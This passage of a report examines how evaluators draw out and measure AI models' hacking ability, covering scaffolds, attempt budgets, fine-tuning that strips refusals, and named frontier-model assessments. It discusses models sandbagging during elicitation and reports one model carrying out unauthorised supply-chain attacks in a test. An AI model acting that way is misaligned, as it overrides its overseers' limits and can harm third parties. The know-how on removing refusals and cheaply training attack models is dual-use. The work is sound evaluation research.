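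The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a much lower score from OpenAI's own test, in which the model solved 19% of high-school tasks in ten attempts, each with up to 30 rounds of tool use. OpenAI used a different set of tasks, which may have been harder, so the gap between 19% and 92% doesn't measure Palisade's skill. But OpenAI allowed at least as many attempts and turns as Palisade did, so a small budget doesn't explain the gap either. In one type of failure OpenAI describes, the model printed large files until they filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Turtayev and colleagues prevented this by cutting every output to 3,500 characters.

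Palisade next invited outsiders to draw out the models' hacking ability. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov ran AI tracks at two hacking competitions, where AI agents and human teams faced the same puzzles. The first event offered $7,500 in prizes and had 403 registered teams. The second was much harder and had 8,129 teams.

| Agent | Solved at first event | Rank | Solved at second event | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
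| CAI, a custom scaffold (about 500 hours) | 19 of 20 | 20 | 20 of 62 | 859 |
| Claude Code, with Palisade's prompts | 19 of 20 | 21 | 5 of 62 | 2,496 |
| Imperturbable, adapted from existing software (17 hours) | 19 of 20 | 33 | Did not enter | – |
| Palisade's own agent from 2024 | 14 of 20 | 66 | 2 of 62 | 3,199 |

Palisade chose the first event's puzzles so that its own agent would solve about half. That agent did somewhat better than expected, but Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, solved 19 with little more than a suitable prompt. The two agents may have used different underlying models, which could explain part of the difference. Still, an evaluator who trusted Palisade's best scaffold from three months earlier would have reported 70% when other entrants got 95%.

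At the second event, about two thirds of the puzzles required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not built its scaffolds to do. Claude Code's five successes are therefore weak evidence of its model's ability. CAI solved four times as many puzzles, so some of its 500 hours, which had seemed unnecessary at the first event, may have gone into making it work in more situations.

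This elicitation cost more than the prize money. The entrant paid for CAI's development, which alone would come to $25,000 at $50 an hour. Evaluators also can't count on the strongest teams entering. Palisade invited nine companies that sell AI for offensive security and none accepted, although the makers of CAI, another such company, volunteered.

### One model under several scaffolds

Researchers separate the scaffold's effect from the model's by running the same model in several scaffolds. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues did this in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), using a mid-level model called alias2-mini on 33 tasks from Cybench. Most of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops both the model and CAI, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

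| Scaffold | Type | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General coding tool from Anthropic | 15 of 33 | $5,122 | $341 |
| Codex | General coding tool from OpenAI | 15 of 33 | $1,713 | $114 |
| GCAI | Small hacking scaffold that a language model wrote and revised | 10 of 33 | $1,279 | $128 |
| Mistral Vibe | General coding tool from Mistral | 10 of 33 | $970 | $97 |
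| CAI | Hacking scaffold | 7 of 33 | $727 | $104 |

CAI had ranked highest among the AI entrants at both competitions, but it came last here. The company limited it to 100 turns and $10 per run, so the comparison partly reflects differences in budget. Even so, the two best scaffolds were coding tools not designed for hacking.

Claude Code and Codex solved the same number of tasks, but each success cost three times as much on average with Claude Code. At those rates, an amateur with $1,000 could pay for about nine successes with Codex or three with Claude Code. An evaluator who reported only the success rate would miss this difference in cost.

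Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a combination of scaffolds works best. Excluding Mistral Vibe, the four scaffolds solved 17 tasks between them when run separately, and 19 when run together with shared notes. But four scaffolds also get four attempts, so a fairer test would compare them with four runs of Codex. Chance matters too, since two tasks changed outcome when the four scaffolds ran again without sharing notes. Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. GCAI has ten successes in the main table but 17 in the discussion of costs. The paper is therefore better evidence for the gap between 7 and 15 than for the one between 17 and 19.

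Other comparisons show even larger differences. In *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, the security company Wiz tested 25 pairings of model and coding tool on 257 hacking challenges and reported that the same model's score could vary by more than 40 percentage points between tools. Tools also tended to do better with models from their own developer. Claude Code averaged 37.5% with Claude models and 28.5% with others. Some of that gap may reflect the strength of the models, but Google's Gemini CLI also did better with Gemini models. In Wiz's results table, *Cyber Model Arena*, GPT-5.2 scored 12.2% in the OpenCode tool and 7.2% in Gemini CLI.

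*SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software flaws, compares a neutral scaffold with the one each model's developer provides. The Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.7% in the neutral scaffold and 16.7% in its developer's, while Qwen3.7-Max went from zero to 13.3%. Kimi took more actions in the neutral scaffold, so its lower score there wasn't due to inactivity. But Kimi's scores correspond to one success and ten successes, which implies roughly 27 tasks in the neutral scaffold and 60 in its developer's. If the task sets did differ, that may explain some of the gap.

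An attacker can get part of this benefit by installing free software. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compares ten models on 200 puzzles and reports that success rose by 9.5 points when the agents worked in Kali Linux, a free operating system, with over 100 security tools installed. If an evaluator leaves those tools out, the agent is worse equipped than almost any real attacker.

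Researchers presenting a new hacking scaffold can easily give it too much credit. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) separates the contributions of the model, a general coding scaffold and features specific to hacking. Its researchers first run plain coding tools with the same model and budget, then credit a specialised scaffold only with its improvement over the best of them. By that standard, CAI added nothing in the Alias Robotics test.

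### Whether newer models gain less from custom scaffolds

If current models need less help, evaluators could skip much of the expert work. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) offers some evidence from software engineering that newer models do need less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 20 points depending on its scaffold (33.6% to 53.6%), while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied by 4.4 points (73.2% to 77.6%).

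The scaffold's effect shrank partly because a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. Compared with the worst scaffold, the best one removed 30% of the older model's failures (20 of 66.4 points) and 16% of the newer models' failures (4.4 of 26.8 points). Measured this way, the effect fell by about half, while in percentage points it fell by about four fifths. The range for the newer models also covers fewer scaffolds and mixes results from two models.

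More capable models may gain more from scaffolds on harder tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) covers five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistants with several difficulty levels. The preregistered prediction was that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results showed the opposite. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from structured scaffolds than Anthropic's two weaker models did, and its accuracy varied by up to 28 points across scaffolds.

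The evidence is thinner for hacking itself. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model because they expected a leading one to solve the easier tasks in any scaffold, which would hide the differences between scaffolds. That is an assumption, though a plausible one for short puzzles. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of capture-the-flag tasks on which human novices with AI tools had struggled. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, later solved every task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process hung. Because Claude Code solved every task, a custom scaffold couldn't have raised the score, but RAND's result doesn't separate the benefit of newer models from that of letting an agent act for itself.

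A scaffold can suit a model without being custom-built. On short puzzles, a current model in a good public coding tool may need little help from a specialist, but it can still do very badly in a tool that doesn't suit it. An evaluator imitating a novice attacker should therefore try the best public tools, including the one from the model's developer. These comparisons are weaker evidence about long attacks on networks, where specialists may still add more.

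### How to tell that more effort no longer helps

Wei and colleagues ask evaluators, at a minimum, to raise the number of attempts and turns until scores stop rising, and to show that scores have levelled off. Of the seven earlier evaluations of hacking ability they list, only two varied the number of turns, and none tried prompt refinement, self-training or changes to the workflow.

Evaluators need to decide in advance how flat a curve must be before they stop. With repeated attempts, the success rate often follows roughly exp(−a·k^(−b)), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are positive constants. This curve keeps rising towards 100%, but more and more slowly. Suppose a model solves 58% of tasks in one attempt and 75% in ten. The formula then predicts 86% for 100 attempts and 92% for 1,000. An evaluator who stops when doubling the attempts would add less than two percentage points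 would stop at around 200.

A curve can also flatten because of a fault in the agent. In the Princeton study, extra turns stopped helping after 40, and the agent often spent its late turns repeating one command. Longer runs also produced more output that the scaffold couldn't read. A newer model may not have these problems. The newest models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, and Kassianik and colleagues saw success at attack tasks climb steadily with spending. A plateau in one model is therefore weak evidence about the next.

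Other techniques may still help after one reaches its limit. In the Princeton experiment, an evaluator who used only repeated attempts might have seen the gains dwindle and stopped, without learning that refining the prompts worked better. Trying a different kind of improvement is a stronger check on whether the model can do better.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the institute standardised its elicitation work in 2025. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, and find and fix glaring failures. They give the model appropriate tools and aim to try every prompting technique that might help. UK AISI doesn't specify when to stop, and it treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms.

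The protocol has researchers report what failed as well as what worked, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. This record could also support a decision to stop elicitation, since a list of ten different techniques that added nothing is better evidence than a statement that the staff did their best. UK AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different skills, expertise and computing power, and a record of what each technique added would help with that.

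When a test has few tasks, an evaluator could easily mistake luck for progress or give up on a change that had helped. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests on 15 customer-service tasks, where changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 27 points and the noise in a single trial was 13 points.

Picking the best of several results biases the score upward. METR recommended that evaluators with several scaffolds run them and use the highest-performing one, which is reasonable if they want to find the most a model can do. But with 36 tasks, a score can have a standard error of up to about 8 points from chance alone. If five equally good scaffolds each ran once, the top score would on average be up to 10 points too high. Evaluators can correct for this by running the winning scaffold again on fresh tasks.

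*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. Evaluators explore freely on two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. They look for a plateau in the tuning score and run the final set only once. If the tuning score has kept rising but the final score is much lower, the later tuning probably fitted the agent to quirks of particular tasks.

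This works poorly on the small benchmarks common in cyber testing. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final set would contain 8 to 12, and one task would change the score by at least 8 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. It also says the document doesn't cover tests of agents, although many of the same practices apply. It defines elicitation as seeking the level of performance relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which doesn't have to be the highest possible score. This definition would allow an evaluator to match an attacker.

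*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score, and recommends testing each model in several scaffolds. An attacker who can switch scaffolds needs only one that works on the chosen target. So evaluators should also count the tasks that at least one setup has solved, and keep trying new setups as long as that count rises faster than it would from rerunning a single setup.

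Even a careful team can run out of ideas before the model reaches its limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more hacking ability in some models than tests before release had measured. Palisade's 2024 agent seemed to have little room to improve when it had solved 95% of InterCode and a more elaborate method added nothing. Three months later, it solved 14 of 20 new puzzles, while five other entries each solved at least 18.

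## Experiments on fine-tuning a model before testing it

Anyone who can use a model can try better prompts or install a better scaffold, but fine-tuning also requires access to the weights or a training service, suitable data and machine-learning skill. An experienced, well-funded hacker may have none of these, so attackers differ more in their ability to fine-tune than in their ability to use any other kind of elicitation.

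Once someone has the weights, how hard it is to fine-tune a model depends on the purpose. Stopping a model from refusing requests takes very little effort. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed refusals from open models by training them on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The toolkit also includes a method that needs no training. Refusals had hidden a greater amount of dangerous ability in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Making a model better at hacking takes more data and skill, and the gains vary widely.

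### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. That budget would use up all the money of a criminal group at RAND's third level, so the attacker better fits the state-sponsored groups at the fourth. The researchers also used OpenAI's best in-house training methods, which few attackers could equal. The test's training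 therefore came close to maximum elicitation, though its scaffold did not.

The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For the hacking version, they then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, mostly at high-school and college level. They gave it a command line, security tools and a web browser, but blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

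The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the trained model scored three percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated networks without help. The network result is weak evidence about the effect of the training, because a test that every model fails can't reveal a small improvement.

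Wallace and colleagues tried two other methods, which did little better. One was to train gpt-oss on solutions from a precursor of o3, and the other was to have it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither added more than four points.

Repeated attempts looked more promising. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of solving a puzzle within k attempts as pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on one attempt and an α below 1 allows for attempts that fail for the same reasons. They calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker could manage this when searching open-source code for flaws, but that it would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. If this extrapolation is right, an attacker who can reset the target would gain far more from retrying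 than from fine-tuning, and wouldn't need the model's weights to retry.

### Why training helped more in biology

The same process raised the biology scores substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests.

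Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to web browsing, neither of which helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task. Even after training, it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The difference between the two fields is therefore poor evidence that biology is easier to teach. To separate willingness from skill, an evaluator can remove the refusals, measure the model, and then train it on the subject. Wallace and colleagues reported results for a model at this intermediate stage.

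Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses. The model misjudged how long commands would take, abandoned promising approaches and guessed at answers. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more puzzles added little, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that general skills matter. Reinforcement learning raised that small security model's scores by 5.8 and 9.7 points on two threat-analysis tests, and by 36 and 45 points on two general question-answering tests.

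The small gain may also be due to the limits of the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffold was basic. The comparisons by Alias Robotics and Wiz showed that changing the scaffold alone can move a model's score by more than 20 points. An attacker who could afford this training could probably also build or obtain a better scaffold.

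### The release decision and its critics

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

They also argued that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models. For biology, they compared it with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and on most tests at least one of these scored about as well. They hadn't fine-tuned those models, which if anything exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. For hacking, they compared it only with o3, a closed model, so the study doesn't show how much gpt-oss added to what open models could do. They also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little to the last.

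METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what it published. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had implemented eight, including five of the six most urgent. The remaining urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the trained model scored below o3, but can't tell how far either model was from the High threshold.

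METR also points out that OpenAI's test excluded some realistic cases because it assumed a single attacker starting from the original model. For example, a biology start-up with more money than that attacker might retrain the model heavily for its own research and publish the new weights, which someone else could then train further. The same could happen with a security company.

### Training small models to hack

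Other researchers achieved larger gains with far less computing. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 on 486 successful attempts at capture-the-flag puzzles. The model's average single-attempt success rate on three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. An earlier project, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), used 9,464 artificial attempts, about twenty times as many.

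Zhuo and colleagues collected their examples by having two other open models attempt puzzles from an educational archive. They gave the models published solutions as hints, which raised the success rate by up to 64% in relative terms, and later deleted the hints from the training data. Their software sets up a puzzle in half a second on average, while an expert can take up to an hour. An attacker with the weights but no training data could use the same approach.

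Training on successful attempts helped Qwen3 but not gpt-oss, probably because gpt-oss had already learned more of the general skills involved. The tests also differed. Two of the three benchmarks that Zhuo and colleagues used contain high-school or university puzzles, whereas Wallace and colleagues trained on easier puzzles and tested on professional ones.

Small models can improve even more on a narrow task. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for Linux privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains full control of it. The model learned from 2,000 example solutions supplied by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open model, and then practised on its own through reinforcement learning. Normann and colleagues tested each model ten times on 12 scenarios, with 20 rounds of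 action per attempt. They kept the test's passwords, file names and similar details out of the training.

| Model | Training for this task | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 40.8% | 0.4 cents |
| Qwen3 4B | Example solutions | 79.2% | 0.3 cents |
| Qwen3 4B | Example solutions, then reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 0.2 cents |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 80.8% | 1.2 cents |
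| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 99.2% | 0.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 100% | 17.6 cents |

The computing for the final model cost about $121, which even an attacker in RAND's lowest category could afford. That doesn't include the time Normann and colleagues spent, or the versions they trained and discarded while comparing six kinds of example and four reward rules. But they published the finished model, along with their data and code, so a novice can now use it without the skill needed to train it.

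An attacker might have little reason to use the fine-tuned small model, because DeepSeek V4 Flash did better without special training and its weights are also public. The small model does have some advantages. It is cheaper per success and fits on one consumer graphics card, so its owner doesn't have to send data elsewhere. In this experiment, fine-tuning mostly brought a small model close to an ability that larger models already had. This gives little evidence of how much a leading model would gain from fine-tuning.

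The improvement was also narrow. The trained model's only failures came in a scenario that required escaping a Docker container, a kind of weakness that Normann and colleagues had left out of the training. It failed eight of ten attempts there, while the untrained Gemma 4 31B succeeded in all ten. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Fine-tuning raised its average score from 6.58 to 9.38 on flaws that let an attacker run commands on another machine, but didn't help on flaws that expose files outside a permitted folder. An evaluator who trains a model on one kind of attack may therefore miss what the same effort would achieve on another.

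More training doesn't always draw out more ability. Under every reward rule Normann and colleagues tried, the model's success on new practice scenarios eventually fell while its success on the training scenarios stayed high. With one rule, which gave a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, success on new scenarios fell from 90% to 75%. An evaluator who used up the computing budget and tested the last version would have underestimated the model.

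### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Normann and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the prompt mattered. The untrained Qwen3 model's success rate ranged from 21.7% to 42.1% across three prompts, while the fully trained version's ranged from 88.3% to 91.7%. Training therefore added at least 46 percentage points to the best result from prompting alone. The comparison somewhat favours training, because nobody spent weeks improving the prompts.

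Before fine-tuning, a model may score low only because it can't operate the test. *Antares* (2026) describes small open models that scored close to zero at locating flaws in program code. They could call tools, but they had never learned to work through a command line and produced useless output when a scaffold required it. Fine-tuning taught them to use the command line, along with security knowledge.

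Researchers have tried to measure how well different methods recover an ability that a model is known to have. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the skills without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. According to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning generally recovered hidden abilities better than prompts containing examples.

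The results of these experiments are clear because the researchers knew which skills they had hidden. An ordinary model has no password, and its hidden skills may be harder to recover. A model may also hold back during training meant to draw its ability out, so its score after fine-tuning could still understate what it can do.

### Whether to fine-tune only when releasing the weights

Under a rule like OpenAI's, which ties fine-tuning to the access people will have, evaluators would normally fine-tune a model only if the developer plans to release its weights. The rule works well when nobody outside the company can train the model and the weights are secure, because a score after heavy training would then not represent any real attacker. The gpt-oss result also suggests that evaluators may lose little by skipping fine-tuning when a model has already been trained extensively, although that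 is one noisy result from 2025.

A small amount of fine-tuning can be useful even for a well-guarded closed model, because after release many thousands of people will try prompts that the evaluators didn't think of. If training on a few dozen examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had much of the ability already, and a better prompt might reveal it. This test may not need many examples, since 33 successful runs were enough to improve the model in the Princeton experiment. A gain after thousands of examples would be weaker evidence that a better prompt could reveal the ability, because the model might have learned something new.

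Theft is a more serious problem for the rule. A developer decides when to release weights and can run the extra tests beforehand, but a theft comes without warning. The most capable thieves are also well equipped to train a model, so an evaluator matching effort to a state attacker should fine-tune a closed model unless there is good reason to think the state couldn't steal it.

The result could also help a developer decide how much to spend on security. If heavy training adds almost nothing to a model's hacking score, as with gpt-oss, someone who steals the model mainly gains a copy that the developer can't monitor and that will soon stop refusing requests.

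A public fine-tuning service gives attackers some of this access without theft. The developer provides the hardware and runs the training, so customers need much less skill, though they still need data. The developer can inspect that data and close accounts, but harmful intent may be hard to spot. For example, Zhuo and colleagues took their training puzzles from an archive used to teach security, and a legitimate company might upload the same material. Wallace and colleagues note that ordinary training in science or security can also produce a dangerous skill. Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which even harmless training data weakened a model's refusals.

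Before such a service opens, evaluators should fine-tune the model through it and test the result, even if the model didn't need this test when customers couldn't train it. The training methods, limits and data checks should be the same ones that will apply to customers. This takes less effort than OpenAI's worst-case study, because customers don't get unrestricted control of the weights or the company's best training methods.

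For open models, fine-tuning and testing once before release may not be enough, because better data and training methods will appear later. Even evaluators who match their effort to a novice attacker need to estimate what the most capable person likely to publish a fine-tuned version could achieve, because the novice could use that version.

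## How effort was set in published assessments of frontier models

Company policies leave evaluators a lot of freedom over elicitation effort, and published assessments are the best evidence of how they use it. Evaluators rarely publish everything a reader needs to interpret a score: which attacker they had in mind, how many tokens and attempts they allowed, whose scaffold they used, whether the safeguards were off, whether anyone fine-tuned the model, how long experts worked on it, and what the score helped to decide.

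### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it was sure of the model's rating. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited this preliminary evidence as one of two reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small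 group of testers at first.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes results on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI allowed five attempts at each of 41 flaws and gave full credit if any attempt ran code of the model's choosing. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so further elicitation couldn't have raised the score. Some of that success probably came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

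The number of attempts varied between benchmarks. On SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering on 262 compiled programs, OpenAI reported results for one attempt and for four. With four, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. For ExploitGym, which contains 869 known flaws, OpenAI plotted the success rate against the number of tokens the model wrote, much like the curves Wei proposed. It kept the agents offline in this test to discourage cheating and attempts to escape, although an attacker would have internet access. OpenAI doesn't link any of these settings to a particular attacker.

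The most demanding tests used real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating-system kernel, along with ordinary debugging tools, web access and a goal. Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding tool, and could use up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the job). After 29 hours, it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In the kernel test, it broke in within 12 hours.

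The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer Astra away from dead ends. OpenAI acknowledges that human researchers usually give both kinds of help when they use an AI agent to look for flaws. It banned this help to test what Astra could do on its own, which is also what the Critical threshold concerns. A state agency would have no reason to follow this rule, so the test probably understates what a state could achieve with Astra.

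OpenAI doesn't give the cost of these runs, but we can estimate it roughly from AISI's figures. AISI spent $429 to run GPT-6 Astra for 42.6 hours on the Zero Energy range, or about $10 an hour. If all 64 subagents worked continuously at that rate, the browser attack would have cost about $26,000 and the kernel attack about $7,700. A professional hacker at RAND's second level, who has $10,000, could afford only the kernel attack, while a criminal group at the third level could easily afford either. The actual costs could be lower if most subagents were idle much of the time, or higher because OpenAI used Astra's most intensive reasoning setting.

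These would be the costs of successful runs only. OpenAI says it ran several such evaluations, on targets "including" a browser and a kernel, but doesn't say how many targets or runs. If Astra also failed on eight other targets, the cost per success would be much higher. The number of targets also matters for the rating, because one of the two ways to reach Critical is to break into "many" hardened systems.

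It is also unclear which safeguards were active when the experts tested Astra. OpenAI's September announcement gives benchmark results for Astra under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. Astra completed 92% of requests for demonstration exploits and 76.9% of requests to imitate an attacker, but only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. If the experts used the same access, refusals may have lowered Astra's results. In its biology tests, OpenAI addressed this by counting refusals as successes or by using a version of the model trained to be helpful whatever the request. It mentions neither method for the cyber tests, although its framework calls for a version that almost never refuses.

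OpenAI doesn't mention any fine-tuning for hacking either, which is consistent with its policy, since it hasn't released Astra's weights. But it warns that fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds might reveal more hacking ability.

The system card describes the attackers in its section on safeguards, separately from the test settings. OpenAI considered both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and three kinds of disaster: a self-spreading exploit, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI gives more detail about the effort it put into attacking its own safeguards than about the effort it put into eliciting Astra's hacking ability. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, counting only the computing used by the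 model under attack. OpenAI gives no comparable total for the capability tests.

### Outside tests of Astra

OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, and the results gave less support to the Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tasks. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the layer that normally contains such an attack.

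OpenAI's experts, by contrast, reported that Astra escaped the sandbox in an official release of a browser. Effort could explain the difference, since they let Astra work for 41 hours in total with many subagents. Internet access, which OpenAI's experts allowed and Irregular didn't, or the choice of browser could also explain it. Irregular didn't publish its token budget, number of attempts or scaffold, so outsiders can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

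Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol solved a similar share at each level: 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, doing better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. A failure on an "easy" challenge may therefore have had little to do with how hard the hacking was. Irregular could check this by rerunning some of the easy failures with a different scaffold or a longer limit.

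Another Irregular benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, defines its attacker more clearly. A model must carry out an attack with many dependent steps, in an environment that can include monitoring tools and simulated employees. Irregular describes four kinds of user, from someone with almost no technical knowledge to a state team, and says the benchmark focuses on the less skilled ones, who would depend on the model to plan the attack. Astra succeeded in 59% of its runs on average, compared with 27% for Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

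That result is more useful for judging what a novice could do than a score on isolated puzzles, because the model coordinates the attack itself. But Irregular's published results don't include a comparison with novices working without Astra. A real novice would also have had to get past the safeguards on the public version. Irregular estimates that a success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, assuming both models had the same price per token.

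AISI had little time with Astra before its release. It ran four tests of how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, but couldn't complete the ones in which Astra would have used tools. Astra's later success on Zero Energy is stronger evidence of hacking ability, because AISI turned the safeguards off and reported the tokens, hours and cost.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another AISI test, this one of Astra's behaviour. Astra was given a hard simulated challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, with internet access apparently available by accident. Other models simulated the results of every action, so no real network was at risk. AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The test shows what Astra tried to do, but not whether the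 same attacks would have worked on real systems.

### Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's range

AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026. Anthropic's model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to finish the range. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still rising at the token limit, and AISI expected it to keep improving with more tokens.

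In May, a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version may be better, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, a gap of at least three successes in either direction would occur by chance about 26% of the time. AISI's repeat of the test was still useful, because anyone who had treated 30% as the model's limit in April would have been wrong a month later, whether because of the new version or because of luck.

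AISI described its token budget and number of attempts clearly, but not the rest of its elicitation. Its April post names no scaffold and doesn't mention fine-tuning, expert time or safeguards. It also doesn't specify an attacker, though the test assumes someone who already has access to the victim's network and can direct the model. AISI concludes that such a person could use the model to attack small, weakly defended businesses, but warns that the result may not apply to well-defended systems.

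The model also failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the industrial equipment, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. AISI could have started the model beyond that network, where an attacker with an insider's help might start. This would have produced a score for one kind of attacker without a larger token budget.

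For individual puzzles, AISI set the token budget by difficulty. It allowed recent models 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones, with five attempts in each case. The levels, which run from "technical non-expert" to "expert", describe how much skill a person would need for the task, not the skill of an attacker using the model. A novice attacker could give a model 50 million tokens on an expert task.

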